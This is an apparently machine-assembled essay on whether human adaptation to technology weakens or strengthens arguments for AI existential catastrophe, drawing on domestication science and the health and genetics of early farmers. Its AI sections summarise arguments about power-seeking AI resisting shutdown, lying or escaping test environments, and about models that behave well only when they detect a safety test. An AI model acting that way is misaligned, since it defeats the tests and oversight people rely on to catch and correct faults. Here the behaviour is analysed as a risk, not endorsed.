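# Does Human Adaptation to Technology Weaken or Strengthen the Case for AI Catastrophe?

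## How adaptation enters the argument about AI catastrophe

People adapt to a new technology when they, their customs or their institutions change to better fit the conditions it creates. Humans have long done this. The earliest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and people today could not survive without tools. In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, the archaeologist Högberg (2026) argues that the capacity for change that allowed humans to spread to every continent will also shape how they live with artificial intelligence. He does not predict whether that will go well.

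Writers on AI risk draw on this history in two opposite ways. Some reason that societies adjusted to electricity and the car, and will probably adjust to AI before it does irreparable damage. Others worry about the adjustment itself, because people and organisations that arrange their lives around AI could give up the skills and influence they would need to stay in charge. The word "adaptation" supports neither side, since people can adapt to new conditions and still be worse off, like a commuter who gets used to a two-hour drive.

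### Two routes to catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents two influential definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition covers humanity's extinction or an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive, while Nick Bostrom's older one covers all "Earth-originating intelligent life". Both require the loss to be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

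In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control before society can respond. The worry rests on the ideas that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that very different goals call for the same means, such as getting resources and not being switched off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) stated the argument as six premises: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and understand what power would do for them; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power and do great damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. He put the chance that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it above 10% a year later,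 while calling his estimate highly unstable.

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a fast takeover, but a fast one would be much harder to stop. He thinks it plausible that weaker systems will misbehave first, by lying or breaking out of test environments, and that these "warning shots" could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. If capabilities improve very quickly, there will be little time between the first warning and systems that nobody can correct. Carlsmith would count a takeover as an existential catastrophe even if people survived it, and he compares their position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. He grants that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but he is concerned that humans will lose it by accident.

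Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea as a contrast to takeover, since it doesn't require any AI system to plot. Firms and governments hand over work and decisions because machines do them better or more cheaply, and institutions that once depended on people no longer do. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but can no longer direct resources to ends they choose. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't get even necessities, which could lead to extinction.

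Permanence is the deciding factor here too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who can still take back a decision, or replace the system that makes it, have not permanently lost anything.

Researchers disagree about whether a slow process can count as an existential catastrophe. Ord wrote that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh finds that too narrow and describes a path in which many lesser harms gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes a sudden, irreversible collapse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses "loss of control" broadly, to cover people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. A definition based on what humanity permanently loses, rather than how quickly, would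 include both sudden and gradual catastrophes.

### Four kinds of adaptation

Adaptations differ in what changes, how fast it changes and who pays.

| Kind | What changes | Rough pace | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | How common inherited gene variants are | Many generations | People whose variants fit badly, who die early or leave fewer children |
| Personal skill | What one person can do | Weeks to years | The learner, and anyone the learner's mistakes hurt |
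| Cultural | Shared habits, norms and expectations | Years to generations | Often people who had no say in the new custom |
| Institutional | Laws, organisations, standards, infrastructure | Years to decades | Taxpayers and firms, and people who come to harm before the rules arrive |

The car shows all four, though the genetic case is hypothetical. People take some months to learn to drive, and pedestrians learn to judge the speed of traffic. As people learned these skills, they lost older ones, and hardly any driver today could harness a horse. Customs also changed, as parents taught their children to keep off streets where earlier children had played. Nobody asked the children whether they accepted that loss.

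Institutions then introduced driving tests, speed limits and crash standards. In the United Kingdom, collisions involving pedestrians rose and later fell. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) credits part of the fall in pedestrian deaths to speed limits and road safety campaigns, as well as people's own caution. It also mentions the airbag, an invention that addressed a danger created by cars.

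People would adapt genetically to the car if, for example, an inherited trait made some of them slower to notice traffic and enough of those people died on the roads before having children. The trait would then become rarer, and later generations would be better suited to roads. Cars have been common for only a few generations, which leaves little time for such a change. According to research Högberg cites, the kind of attention needed to hunt with a bow may have developed strongly from about 160,000 years ago and reached the modern range some 60,000 years later. Genetic change can happen faster than that, but any adaptation to AI in the coming decades will happen mostly through learning. The last three kinds in the table all spread by learning, and "cultural adaptation" in its wide sense covers all three.

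When writing about AI, Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" more narrowly, to mean reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They borrow from climate policy, which distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for a warmer climate. A company that trains its staff to spot fraudulent emails is adapting in this sense, while a developer that stops its model from writing such emails is changing the capability or who can use it. Adaptation in this sense lowers expected harm by definition. Adaptation in the general sense may not, and much confusion comes from switching between the two meanings.

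### Three meanings of success

A claim that people "adapted successfully" to a technology can mean that the population grew, that individuals lived better, or that people kept control. Keeping control here means being able to decide how to live and to change course if they disliked the result.

A population can grow while its quality of life falls, and its quality of life can rise while it loses control over its own affairs. For example, a town of 20,000 people might get a motorway and grow to 40,000 in ten years, but life there might get worse as residents spend far longer in traffic and breathe worse air. A car company might then move in, pay high wages and clean up the air, but also buy the housing, the roads and the local newspaper, until the council cannot refuse it anything. Residents would then live better than they ever did but have less say than before in how the town is run.

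Kulveit and colleagues describe the same split across a whole economy, which they call "relative disempowerment". Pay for human work has made up around 60% of US output for over a century. If AI pushed that share towards zero, people might still live well on investments or a basic income while they had less and less say in economic decisions, and measured growth would be excellent throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise allow that humanity could permanently lose its influence "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity".

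The choice of measure therefore determines what a historical example can show. Population figures are relevant to extinction, and measures of human control are relevant to disempowerment. People who say that a technology worked out well are probably most often thinking of living standards, which do not directly measure either risk.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are a main source for the first argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they hold that people, organisations and institutions set the pace at which a technology spreads (its diffusion), however fast the inventors work. Their example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, factories had little extra productivity to show for electric motors. The gains came once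 owners had redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, and they offer this as the median outcome, without claiming certainty. In a general form, the argument from past adaptation has four premises:

- **P1.** Societies adapted to earlier major technologies, and none of those technologies caused an existential catastrophe.
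- **P2.** They managed it because the technologies spread slowly enough, and did damage of a kind limited enough, for people to notice and respond.
- **P3.** AI will leave similar room to notice and respond.
- **P4.** People will use that room, and their responses will work.
- **Conclusion.** Societies will probably adapt to AI before it causes catastrophe.

The argument from harmful adaptation draws mainly on Kulveit and colleagues:

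- **H1.** People have influence over the economy, culture and the state partly because these need human work, skill and cooperation.
- **H2.** As AI improves, people and organisations will adapt by handing it more tasks and decisions, and each step will look sensible to whoever takes it.
- **H3.** Together these steps will wear away skills, shift what people value (value drift) and reduce their influence.
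- **H4.** Past some point people will be unable to reverse the loss, even if they want to.
- **H5.** A permanent loss of influence on this scale is an existential catastrophe.
- **Conclusion.** Adapting to AI may itself bring about catastrophe.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises, and none of them reaches every step of either argument.

| Evidence | Past adaptation | Harmful adaptation |
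|---|---|---|
| Economic history, such as electrification | P1, P2 | H1 |
| Ancient DNA and skeletons | P1, and who paid for adapting | – |
| Studies of domestication | – | H3, H4, by analogy |
| The record of accidents and safety rules | P2, P4 | H4 |
| Figures on AI use | P3 | H2 |
| Experiments on AI users | P4 | H3 |
| Formal models | P3 | H1, H4 |

A sudden takeover would threaten P3 most directly, because it would leave no time to learn from mistakes. The argument from harmful adaptation does not depend on such speed, and is fully compatible with P1, P2 and the slow spread of AI.

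The sharpest disagreement is between P4 and H4, over whether people who see trouble coming will be able to do something about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, societies move towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies, he argues, interpret what is happening, organise and resist. That would count for P4 and against H4, although Jedlička doesn't expect a calm adjustment, because he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict.

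Carlsmith offers examples on both sides. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were converging on a consensus in the 1980s, and global warming is still getting worse.

Elsewhere the two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because "adaptation" means different things in each. The first is mostly about institutions and customs that reduce harm, with success measured by survival and welfare. The second is about people and organisations fitting themselves to AI, and about who keeps control. Both kinds of adaptation can happen at once. A hospital might add careful checks on its diagnostic AI in the same year that its junior doctors stop learning to read scans. It would have adapted well if judged by missed diagnoses, but not if judged by whether it could still run without the system.

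### How far AI had come by late 2026

By the end of 2026, a great many people were using AI, though it filled only a small part of most working days. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in July that it had passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). It later put the figure at 1.2 billion, after a gain of 200 million in two months (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, 2026).

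Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports survey data showing that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 40.7% six months earlier. Yet AI accounted for only 6.3% of work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of those hours. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which analyzes the same survey series, finds a similar pattern across occupations. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

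Heavy use is growing much faster. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. A defender of P3 can cite the 6.3% of work hours, while a defender of H2 can cite the growth in near-daily use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, describes progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, and in abilities that help automate AI research. Some models could tell a test from real use. In August, the Singapore document still rated AI systems' abilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but it noted growing evidence of the relevant skills and cases in which systems had used them. That rating relies on the February report, so it describes models older than those in use by December.

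## What domestication is, and who would be domesticated

Farm animals and crops are the best-known examples of species that changed to live with another species, and many can no longer survive on their own. Some writers on AI compare people to breeders and AI systems to livestock, while others compare people to the livestock. How well either comparison fits depends partly on what domestication is, which scholars have argued about since the nineteenth century.

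### Five definitions and four test cases

*Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares about fifty published definitions of domestication. They disagree about whether it has to benefit people, whether anyone has to intend it, and whether one side has to control the other. Charles Reed, who edited a volume on the origins of agriculture, wrote in 1978 that he had got lost in the "semantic bog" around the word and now kept out of it.

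In an influential account, *Core Questions in Domestication Research* (2015), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder describes domestication as a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. It lasts many generations, and one organism gains significant influence over the reproduction and care of another to get a steadier supply of something it wants. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) narrows this to mutualisms in which one species controls the other's fitness, meaning its success at surviving and reproducing. Neither definition requires the domesticating species to be human.

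Spengler and colleagues drop both benefit and control, and define domestication as any inherited change in a population's traits that results from its interactions with people. They accept that this covers garden weeds, birds at a feeder and "even yourself". Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define it as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to surroundings people have created. They call a population domestic only if it can't sustain itself anywhere else. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that this definition includes bed bugs but excludes racehorses and broiler chickens. He prefers an idea that goes back to Darwin, in which a domesticated population supplies something people use and evolves to supply more of it.

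The definitions agree about wheat and not much else:

| Definition | Dogs | Wheat | House sparrows | Fungi farmed by ants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeder: influence, and both sides gain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Purugganan: control of fitness | Yes if people breed them, otherwise doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spengler and colleagues: inherited change from dealings with people | Yes | Yes | Yes, if their inherited traits have changed | No |
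| Lord and colleagues: cannot live without human surroundings | Yes, except dingoes | Yes, if treated like maize | Yes | No |
| Kohl: evolves to be more useful to people | Yes, if they serve people | Yes | No | No |

Lord and colleagues report that between 76 and 83% of all dogs live outside direct human control, so a strict test of control fits kennel dogs better than village dogs. Their own test handles some farm animals poorly. It excludes horses because herds do well without people, and broiler chickens because they reproduce poorly unless someone carefully manages their feed.

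Kohl's more serious objection is that a population could become domestic by this test without evolving. Honey bees nest in hollow trees and in buildings. If people felled all the trees, the same bees would depend on buildings and would count as domestic. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, make a similar point about cats. Spengler grew up in upstate New York, where he often saw cats living deep in the forest. Conservation has since helped coyotes recover there, and feral cats are now a rare sight. By the test that Lord and colleagues propose, this conservation work counts as domesticating cats.

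That is probably a flaw for a biologist, but it is still a good description of how dependence can arise, because a population can lose its alternatives without changing at all.

### Selection that nobody planned

People can change a crop or an animal without meaning to. They keep the individuals they value and destroy the others, and the breed slowly changes. Darwin called this unconscious selection.

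Wheat shows how domestication works. Wild wheat drops its grain when ripe, which scatters the seed. A few plants carry a mutation that keeps the grain on the ear. Anyone who harvests ripe ears will bring home a disproportionate share of grain from those plants, and if some of it goes back into the ground, next year's field will have more of them. The change helps the farmer but leaves the wheat with little chance of spreading by itself.

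Some invented figures show how much the pace can vary. Suppose 1% of plants hold on to their grain, and harvesters collect 90% of the grain from those plants but only 60% from the rest. If all the seed comes from the harvest, the ratio of holding plants to scattering plants grows by half each year, and holding plants become the majority after 12 harvests. If the ratio grows by only 0.5% a year, perhaps because people gather the grain early or because the field mostly reseeds itself, reaching a majority takes more than 900 years. Someone who farmed that field for 40 years wouldn't notice the change, because the share of holding plants would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%.

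*Domestication and the evolution of crops* (Alam and Purugganan, 2024) reports that the archaeological evidence increasingly points to weak, unconscious selection over long periods. Researchers once thought that domestication could have been fast. Genetic evidence also supports slow domestication. If early farmers had taken a few plants and bred them intensively, the crop would have lost much of its genetic diversity at the start. But domesticated South American beans from 600 to 2,500 years ago were as diverse as wild beans are today, so the loss seen in modern varieties came later. Maize and squash began to change more than 9,000 years ago, but recognisable large-scale food production in the same region appears only about 4,000 years ago.

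Traits that look like a farmer's choice may have another origin. Lord and colleagues cite an analysis of ancient grains which suggests that large seeds evolved because seedlings in crowded fields competed with each other. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) write in *Unravelling domestication* that seed size in cereals increased for a few millennia before the rate of change levelled off. Lord and colleagues also describe how dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, and how people took more than 500 years to make a habit of eating them.

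*The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) describes how animals could become domesticated without deliberate selection, beginning with those drawn to human settlements. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (Brooker, Casey and colleagues, 2020) reports something similar on a reef in Belize, with no humans involved. Longfin damselfish defend the patches of algae they feed on, and swarms of tiny shrimps shelter there during the day. When the researchers removed the fish, predators struck the swarms far more often. The shrimps' waste seems to fertilise the algae, and damselfish with shrimps had better energy reserves than those without. The tie is loose, since the shrimps leave every night, but both species benefit and presumably neither planned it.

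Some archaeologists still argue that people in one part of the Near East domesticated their first crops quickly and on purpose. Even Spengler and colleagues, who favour the slow model, allow that a single cross between two kinds of tree could have produced a new crop almost at once.

If nobody planned domestication, it is less obvious who domesticated whom. David Rindos raised this question in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984) and answered that one might equally well say "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them". He was measuring evolutionary success by number of descendants, not claiming that plants make choices. By that measure, grasses such as wheat benefited enormously from human labour, whether or not farming was good for the farmers.

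Rindos's reversal shows which species gained from domestication, not which one is in control. One species can control another's breeding and still depend on it. Farmers decide where wheat grows and which seed to sow, but they can't give wheat up, because today's population is far too large to live by gathering wild food.

Ants began farming fungi some 60 million years ago and have taken this much further. Nygaard and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis*, compared the genes of seven ant species and the fungi they grow. Early on, the ants lost the ability to make arginine, a building block of proteins. The fungi lost a key part of an enzyme for breaking down lignin, the tough material in wood, and now produce fewer of the enzymes that digest plants. Stelate and Shik (2025), in *Evidence of cellular adaptations in a fungal cultivar*, describe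 how leafcutter ants bring the fungus cut leaves and eat the swollen cells it grows. The fungus provides the arginine that the ants can't make, and the ants have passed the fungus down from colony to colony for millions of years. So although the ants control how their crop spreads, they and the fungus are about equally dependent on each other.

### Did people domesticate themselves?

Some researchers think humans have already gone through something like domestication, without a domesticator. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, our ancestors became less aggressive because of selection within their own groups, and their bodies changed as a side effect. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham, in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), suggests that group members banded together to kill violent bullies, which made the tendency to lash out rarer over many generations. Brian Hare, in *Survival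 of the Friendliest* (2017), puts more weight on the advantages of being friendly and cooperative.

Part of the evidence comes from skulls. In *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity* (2014), Cieri and colleagues compared 13 human skulls more than 80,000 years old with 41 later prehistoric ones and over 1,300 from recent times. They found that brow ridges had shrunk and faces had become shorter, and linked these changes to lower testosterone and greater tolerance. Some of the evidence is genetic. Zanella and colleagues (2019) connected the evolution of the modern human face to BAZ1B, a gene that affects the embryonic cells from which the face develops. People with Williams syndrome lack one copy of this gene and of several neighbouring ones, and they tend to be unusually friendly.

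All this depends on the "domestication syndrome", a set of traits such as floppy ears, small teeth and short faces that supposedly accompanies tameness. The most famous evidence for it is a Soviet experiment, begun in 1959, in which scientists bred the tamest foxes from fur farms and saw some of these traits appear. But *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord et al., 2020) traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms in eastern Canada, where some of the traits already existed. Lord and colleagues add that identifying domestic populations by the syndrome is circular, because testing whether the syndrome exists requires knowing beforehand which populations are domestic.

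They also reject the term for humans. They argue that people can't be more or less adapted to the human environment because people create it, and that "self-domestication" is a loaded name for ordinary natural selection. Purugganan also doubts that humans are domesticated. Ancient people may well have become gentler, but that doesn't show that anything domesticated them.

The argument over brain size is about much more recent changes. Domestic mammals tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives, so a shrinking human brain would fit the hypothesis. DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 skulls in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021) and dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago. Drawing on research on ants, they proposed that people in large societies could share decisions and store knowledge outside their own heads, and so needed smaller brains. Villmoare and Grabowski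 (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such decrease. They objected that over half of the skulls came from the last hundred years or so, and too few from the period of the proposed decrease. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk and that the open questions are when and why.

The shrinking brain is a poor precedent for AI. Even if DeSilva is right about the date, a change over 3,000 years, or more than a hundred generations, is far too slow to matter in the coming decades. A smaller brain might also simply reflect a smaller body.

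### AI as the domesticate

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve much as living things do. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. AI meets all three conditions because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that don't sell.

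Hendrycks argues that a company that lets its AI act with little supervision may beat a more careful rival, and that other companies will then have to follow. Over time, he expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they want anything. For example, if one of two equally good AI assistants stores a firm's records in a form that only it can read, the firm is more likely to be using that one five years later, even if nobody designed it to be hard to replace.

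The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the outcome depends on who or what does the selecting. Natural selection has no foresight, but AI developers do, and they can select for obedience and against aggression, as breeders did with dogs. Even ruthless market competition need not favour selfishness, because customers don't want a product that defies them. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

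Control over reproduction currently supports their reply. Developers decide which models to train, copy and retire, though they give up much of that control when they publish a model for anyone to download and modify. Inheritance also supports it, at least partly. Engineers can deliberately change what passes from one AI model to the next, which includes code, training data and sometimes the model itself, whereas a dog breeder has to wait for a suitable puppy. But a flaw that engineers miss can spread to millions of copies at once.

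The reply is weaker on who selects, because it relies on foresight, and domestication involved much less foresight than the comparison with breeding suggests. Someone who picks the assistant that gives the most pleasing answers is more like an early farmer gathering grain than a breeder with a plan. That kind of selection can still turn out well, as it did with wheat, because people keep what is useful to them.

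Domestication also gave farmers weeds that look like wheat. When farmers pull up every plant that looks different from the crop, the weeds that resemble it are most likely to survive, and the resemblance improves over generations. Biologists call this crop mimicry. Safety tests could have the same effect on AI, since they remove models that misbehave during the test and keep any that misbehave only elsewhere. Some models can already tell a test from real use. The analogy also offers some hope, because Spengler and colleagues note that some mimics eventually became crops themselves.

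Planned selection can also produce traits that nobody wanted. Lord and colleagues point out that dog breeders, by favouring deformed skeletons, created dogs that rarely produce healthy puppies without a vet. Plant breeders made lupins tastier for livestock but less protected against insects. So Friederich and Boudry are right that human selection need not produce selfish AI, but it will reliably remove only the faults that the people selecting can see and care about.

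AI systems would find it hard to go feral for long because they still need chips, electricity and people to maintain both. People could still stop using AI, though they would lose something, since it fills only a small part of most working days.

### People as the domesticates

The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares people themselves to domesticated animals in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). Dairy cows, he writes, are docile and give a lot of milk, but they are less curious and resourceful than their wild ancestors. He fears that people are becoming tame in a similar way, producing data as cows produce milk. Writers on AI worry about a version of this in which machines would keep people safe, fed and entertained, and people would gradually lose the ability to live any other way.

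Taken literally, the claim fails most of the definitions. Lord and colleagues, Spengler and colleagues, and Kohl all define domestication as something that happens through contact with humans, so AI can't be the domesticator. Zeder and Purugganan allow a nonhuman domesticator, but it would have to influence or control how people reproduce, which no AI system does. A dating app may affect who meets whom, but its users can ignore its suggestions or delete it.

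Competition mostly selects habits and organisations, and AI does not select which people have children. If a law firm that uses AI for most of its drafting takes clients from one that doesn't, the second firm may copy it or close. Either way, the second firm's way of working disappears, although its lawyers are all still alive. The lawyers' children inherit no gene for relying on AI, but they grow up with the customs, schools and offices that are left.

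"Taming" would therefore be a better word than "domestication". Spengler and colleagues use it for changes in an individual animal that its offspring do not inherit, so the offspring have to get used to people themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, because a generation that grew up relying on AI could in principle have children who learned to manage without it. But those children would need people able to teach them, and the tools and institutions for living without AI would have to exist.

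The comparison with domestication is strongest on whether people could leave, and here honey bees are a better example than cows. Suppose a bank moves all its customer service to an AI system, closes its branches and lets its staff go. Its customers are as capable as they were a year earlier, but they now depend on the system, just as the bees would depend on buildings once the hollow trees had gone. If enough banks, clinics and government offices do the same, people could become dependent on AI within a few years, with no change in their genes and little change in their characters.

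Some domesticated animals have come to live independently of people. Dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs, are one example. Cats in Australia survive even in remote deserts, because people took them to a continent without their natural competitors. Dependence is therefore not always permanent, which counts against the premise that people could never reverse their loss of influence (H4). But the dingoes and cats had places to live and prey they could catch. People who wanted to leave an economy run by AI would need land, tools and institutions that did not depend on it.

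Controlling AI's reproduction would not be enough to keep people from becoming dependent on it. Fungus-farming ants control where their fungus grows and carry it to each new colony, but they can't make their own arginine and rely on the fungus for it. People could likewise own every AI system and decide which ones to copy, yet be unable to switch them off without going hungry.

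## What farming did to the people who adapted to it

Farming is the best-documented case of people adapting to a technology. It began around 12,000 years ago in the Near East and later arose independently in several other places, and nearly everyone alive today depends on it. Researchers can compare early farmers with the foragers before them because thousands of their skeletons survive, many still containing DNA. Farming greatly increased the human population, but many early farmers grew up smaller and sicker than the foragers had, and in some regions this took thousands of years to improve.

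### Height before and after farming

Adult height is a rough record of childhood health. Children who are often hungry and ill end up shorter than their genes would have allowed, and archaeologists can estimate a person's height from the thigh bone. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, did this for central and south-eastern Europe, in a study of 407 skeletons that spans about 8,000 years. They estimated these average heights:

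| People | Dates | Men (cm) | Women (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 7100–5800 BC | 171.2 | 157.5 |
| First farmers | 5300–4600 BC | 163.4 | 152.0 |
| Bronze Age farmers | 2300–1450 BC | 164.6 | 154.4 |
| Iron Age farmers | 850 BC–AD 100 | 163.5 | 152.8 |
| Early medieval farmers | AD 800–850 | 166.6 | 158.5 |

Men in the first farming villages were nearly 8 cm shorter than the foragers, and women were 5.5 cm shorter. Women didn't regain the foragers' height until the early Middle Ages, about 6,000 years later. Men never regained it in this sample, and the small gains they made could be due to chance.

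The table probably exaggerates the damage. All the foragers come from two settlements on the Danube in Serbia, where people had plenty of fish and were tall even for foragers. The farmers also had different ancestors, because migrants had brought farming to Europe from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* uses ancient DNA to predict height, and reports that Europe's hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived, so some of the height difference was inherited.

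Ancestry can't explain everything, though. Skeletons from the same early farming villages show signs of severe childhood stress and disease. The women ate less animal protein than the men, had worse teeth and died younger.

Researchers have found similar declines in many parts of the world. A 1984 book edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos reported worsening health in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011) reviewed later studies and found that height usually fell. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) lists 14 analyses with the same result, and some exceptions.

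The pattern is less consistent over longer periods. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In most regions people had started getting smaller before they took up farming, so farming can't be the whole cause. In the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, heights stayed roughly level once farming was established, and in China they were fairly stable. Northern Europeans grew taller from about 7,000 years ago.

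South Asians did much worse. According to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*, their height fell by 1.2 standard deviations when they took up farming, or about 3.5 cm off a man's thigh bone. It kept falling slowly into the twentieth century.

People in the Levant and China domesticated local plants over thousands of years while still hunting and gathering. Stock and colleagues see provisional evidence that bodies changed less where the transition was this gradual. One plausible reason is that a poor harvest did less harm to families who could still hunt and gather.

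### Telling selection from migration and chance

Farming also changed people's genes, but this is harder to show because a gene variant can become more common without helping its carriers. Migrants may bring it with them, or it may spread by luck, for example if the few families who carry it in a small village happen to have many children. Directional selection refers only to a sustained rise or fall in a variant's frequency that occurs because the variant affects how many descendants its carriers leave.

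The largest attempt to separate these causes appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Akbari, Perry and colleagues, in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they used people's genetic similarity to one another to predict how common the variant should have been in each person's population. This takes care of most of the effects of migration and shared descent. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. In simplified form, their model is:

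ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s·t + g

Here p is how common the variant was in that person's population, t is the date, g is the part that relatedness explains, α is a constant, and s is the strength of selection. If s is clearly different from zero, the variant's frequency changed in the same direction across many related and unrelated groups, which migration and chance are unlikely to produce.

Before the researchers corrected for ancestry, the variants that predict height seemed to have changed over time, with a probability of less than one in 10¹⁵⁰ of such a trend arising by chance. The correction removed the trend. Of 38 places in the genome where earlier studies had reported selection, 20 failed the new test, mostly because those studies had not fully removed the effects of population mixing.

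Even so, Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome with a more than 99% probability of directional selection. To check the method, they simulated populations without directional selection, which did not reproduce the pattern in the real data. They also estimate that directional selection caused only about 2% of the changes in variant frequency. Migration and chance caused most of the rest.

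Selection on genetic variants that affect blood, immunity and inflammation became stronger in the Bronze Age, plausibly because people had new diets, lived in larger populations and spent more time close to animals. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, rose from almost zero to about 20% in the last 4,000 years, long after people had started eating wheat. It probably protected them against some infection. Another variant, which makes tuberculosis far more dangerous, rose to about 9% and then fell to 3% over the last 3,000 years, which fits the idea that a change that helped people in one period could hurt them in another.

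The study also reports that variants associated today with higher household income and more years of schooling became more common. There were no schools or salaries for most of the period it covers, so selection must have acted on something else. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that the results don't mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier.

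### Milk, starch and the speed of genetic change

Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning. Adults who lack it can get cramps and diarrhoea from fresh milk. A variant near the lactase gene keeps the body making the enzyme for life. Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 1,600 ancient genomes in *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* and found that this variant began to spread about 6,000 years ago. They estimated that carriers left about 2% more descendants per generation (a selection coefficient of 0.0194). Researchers still disagree about why the variant was an advantage. One suggestion is that it helped people survive famines, when diarrhoea that a healthy adult would recover from could be fatal.

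The speed of such a change follows from the same arithmetic as the spread of wheat that holds on to its grain. Compare the number of gene copies that have the variant with the number that don't. With a constant advantage s, the ratio between them grows by a factor of eˢ each generation, which is about 2% here. To get from 1% to 50%, the ratio has to go from 1:99 to 1:1, so it must grow 99-fold:

generations needed = ln(99) / 0.0194 = 4.595 / 0.0194 ≈ 237

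At 28 years per generation, that comes to about 6,600 years. In its first century, the variant would rise only from 1% to about 1.07%.

This calculation assumes that the advantage never changed, that nobody moved in or out, and that luck played no part. It also treats every copy of the variant as equally useful, although one copy is enough to digest milk. Researchers also define s in different ways. Akbari and colleagues count time in double generations, so under their convention the same value of s would mean the rise took twice as long.

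The result is still reasonable for lactase. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* cites figures showing that 71 to 80% of Germans and Austrians today have at least one copy of the variant, so about half of all copies of the gene there have it. That isn't an independent check, because Irving-Pease and colleagues worked out the advantage from the variant's rise. Most variants spread more slowly. The median strength of selection at the places in the genome that Akbari and colleagues identified was 0.86%. At that rate, a variant would take at least 15,000 years to go from 1% to 50%, which is longer than farming has existed.

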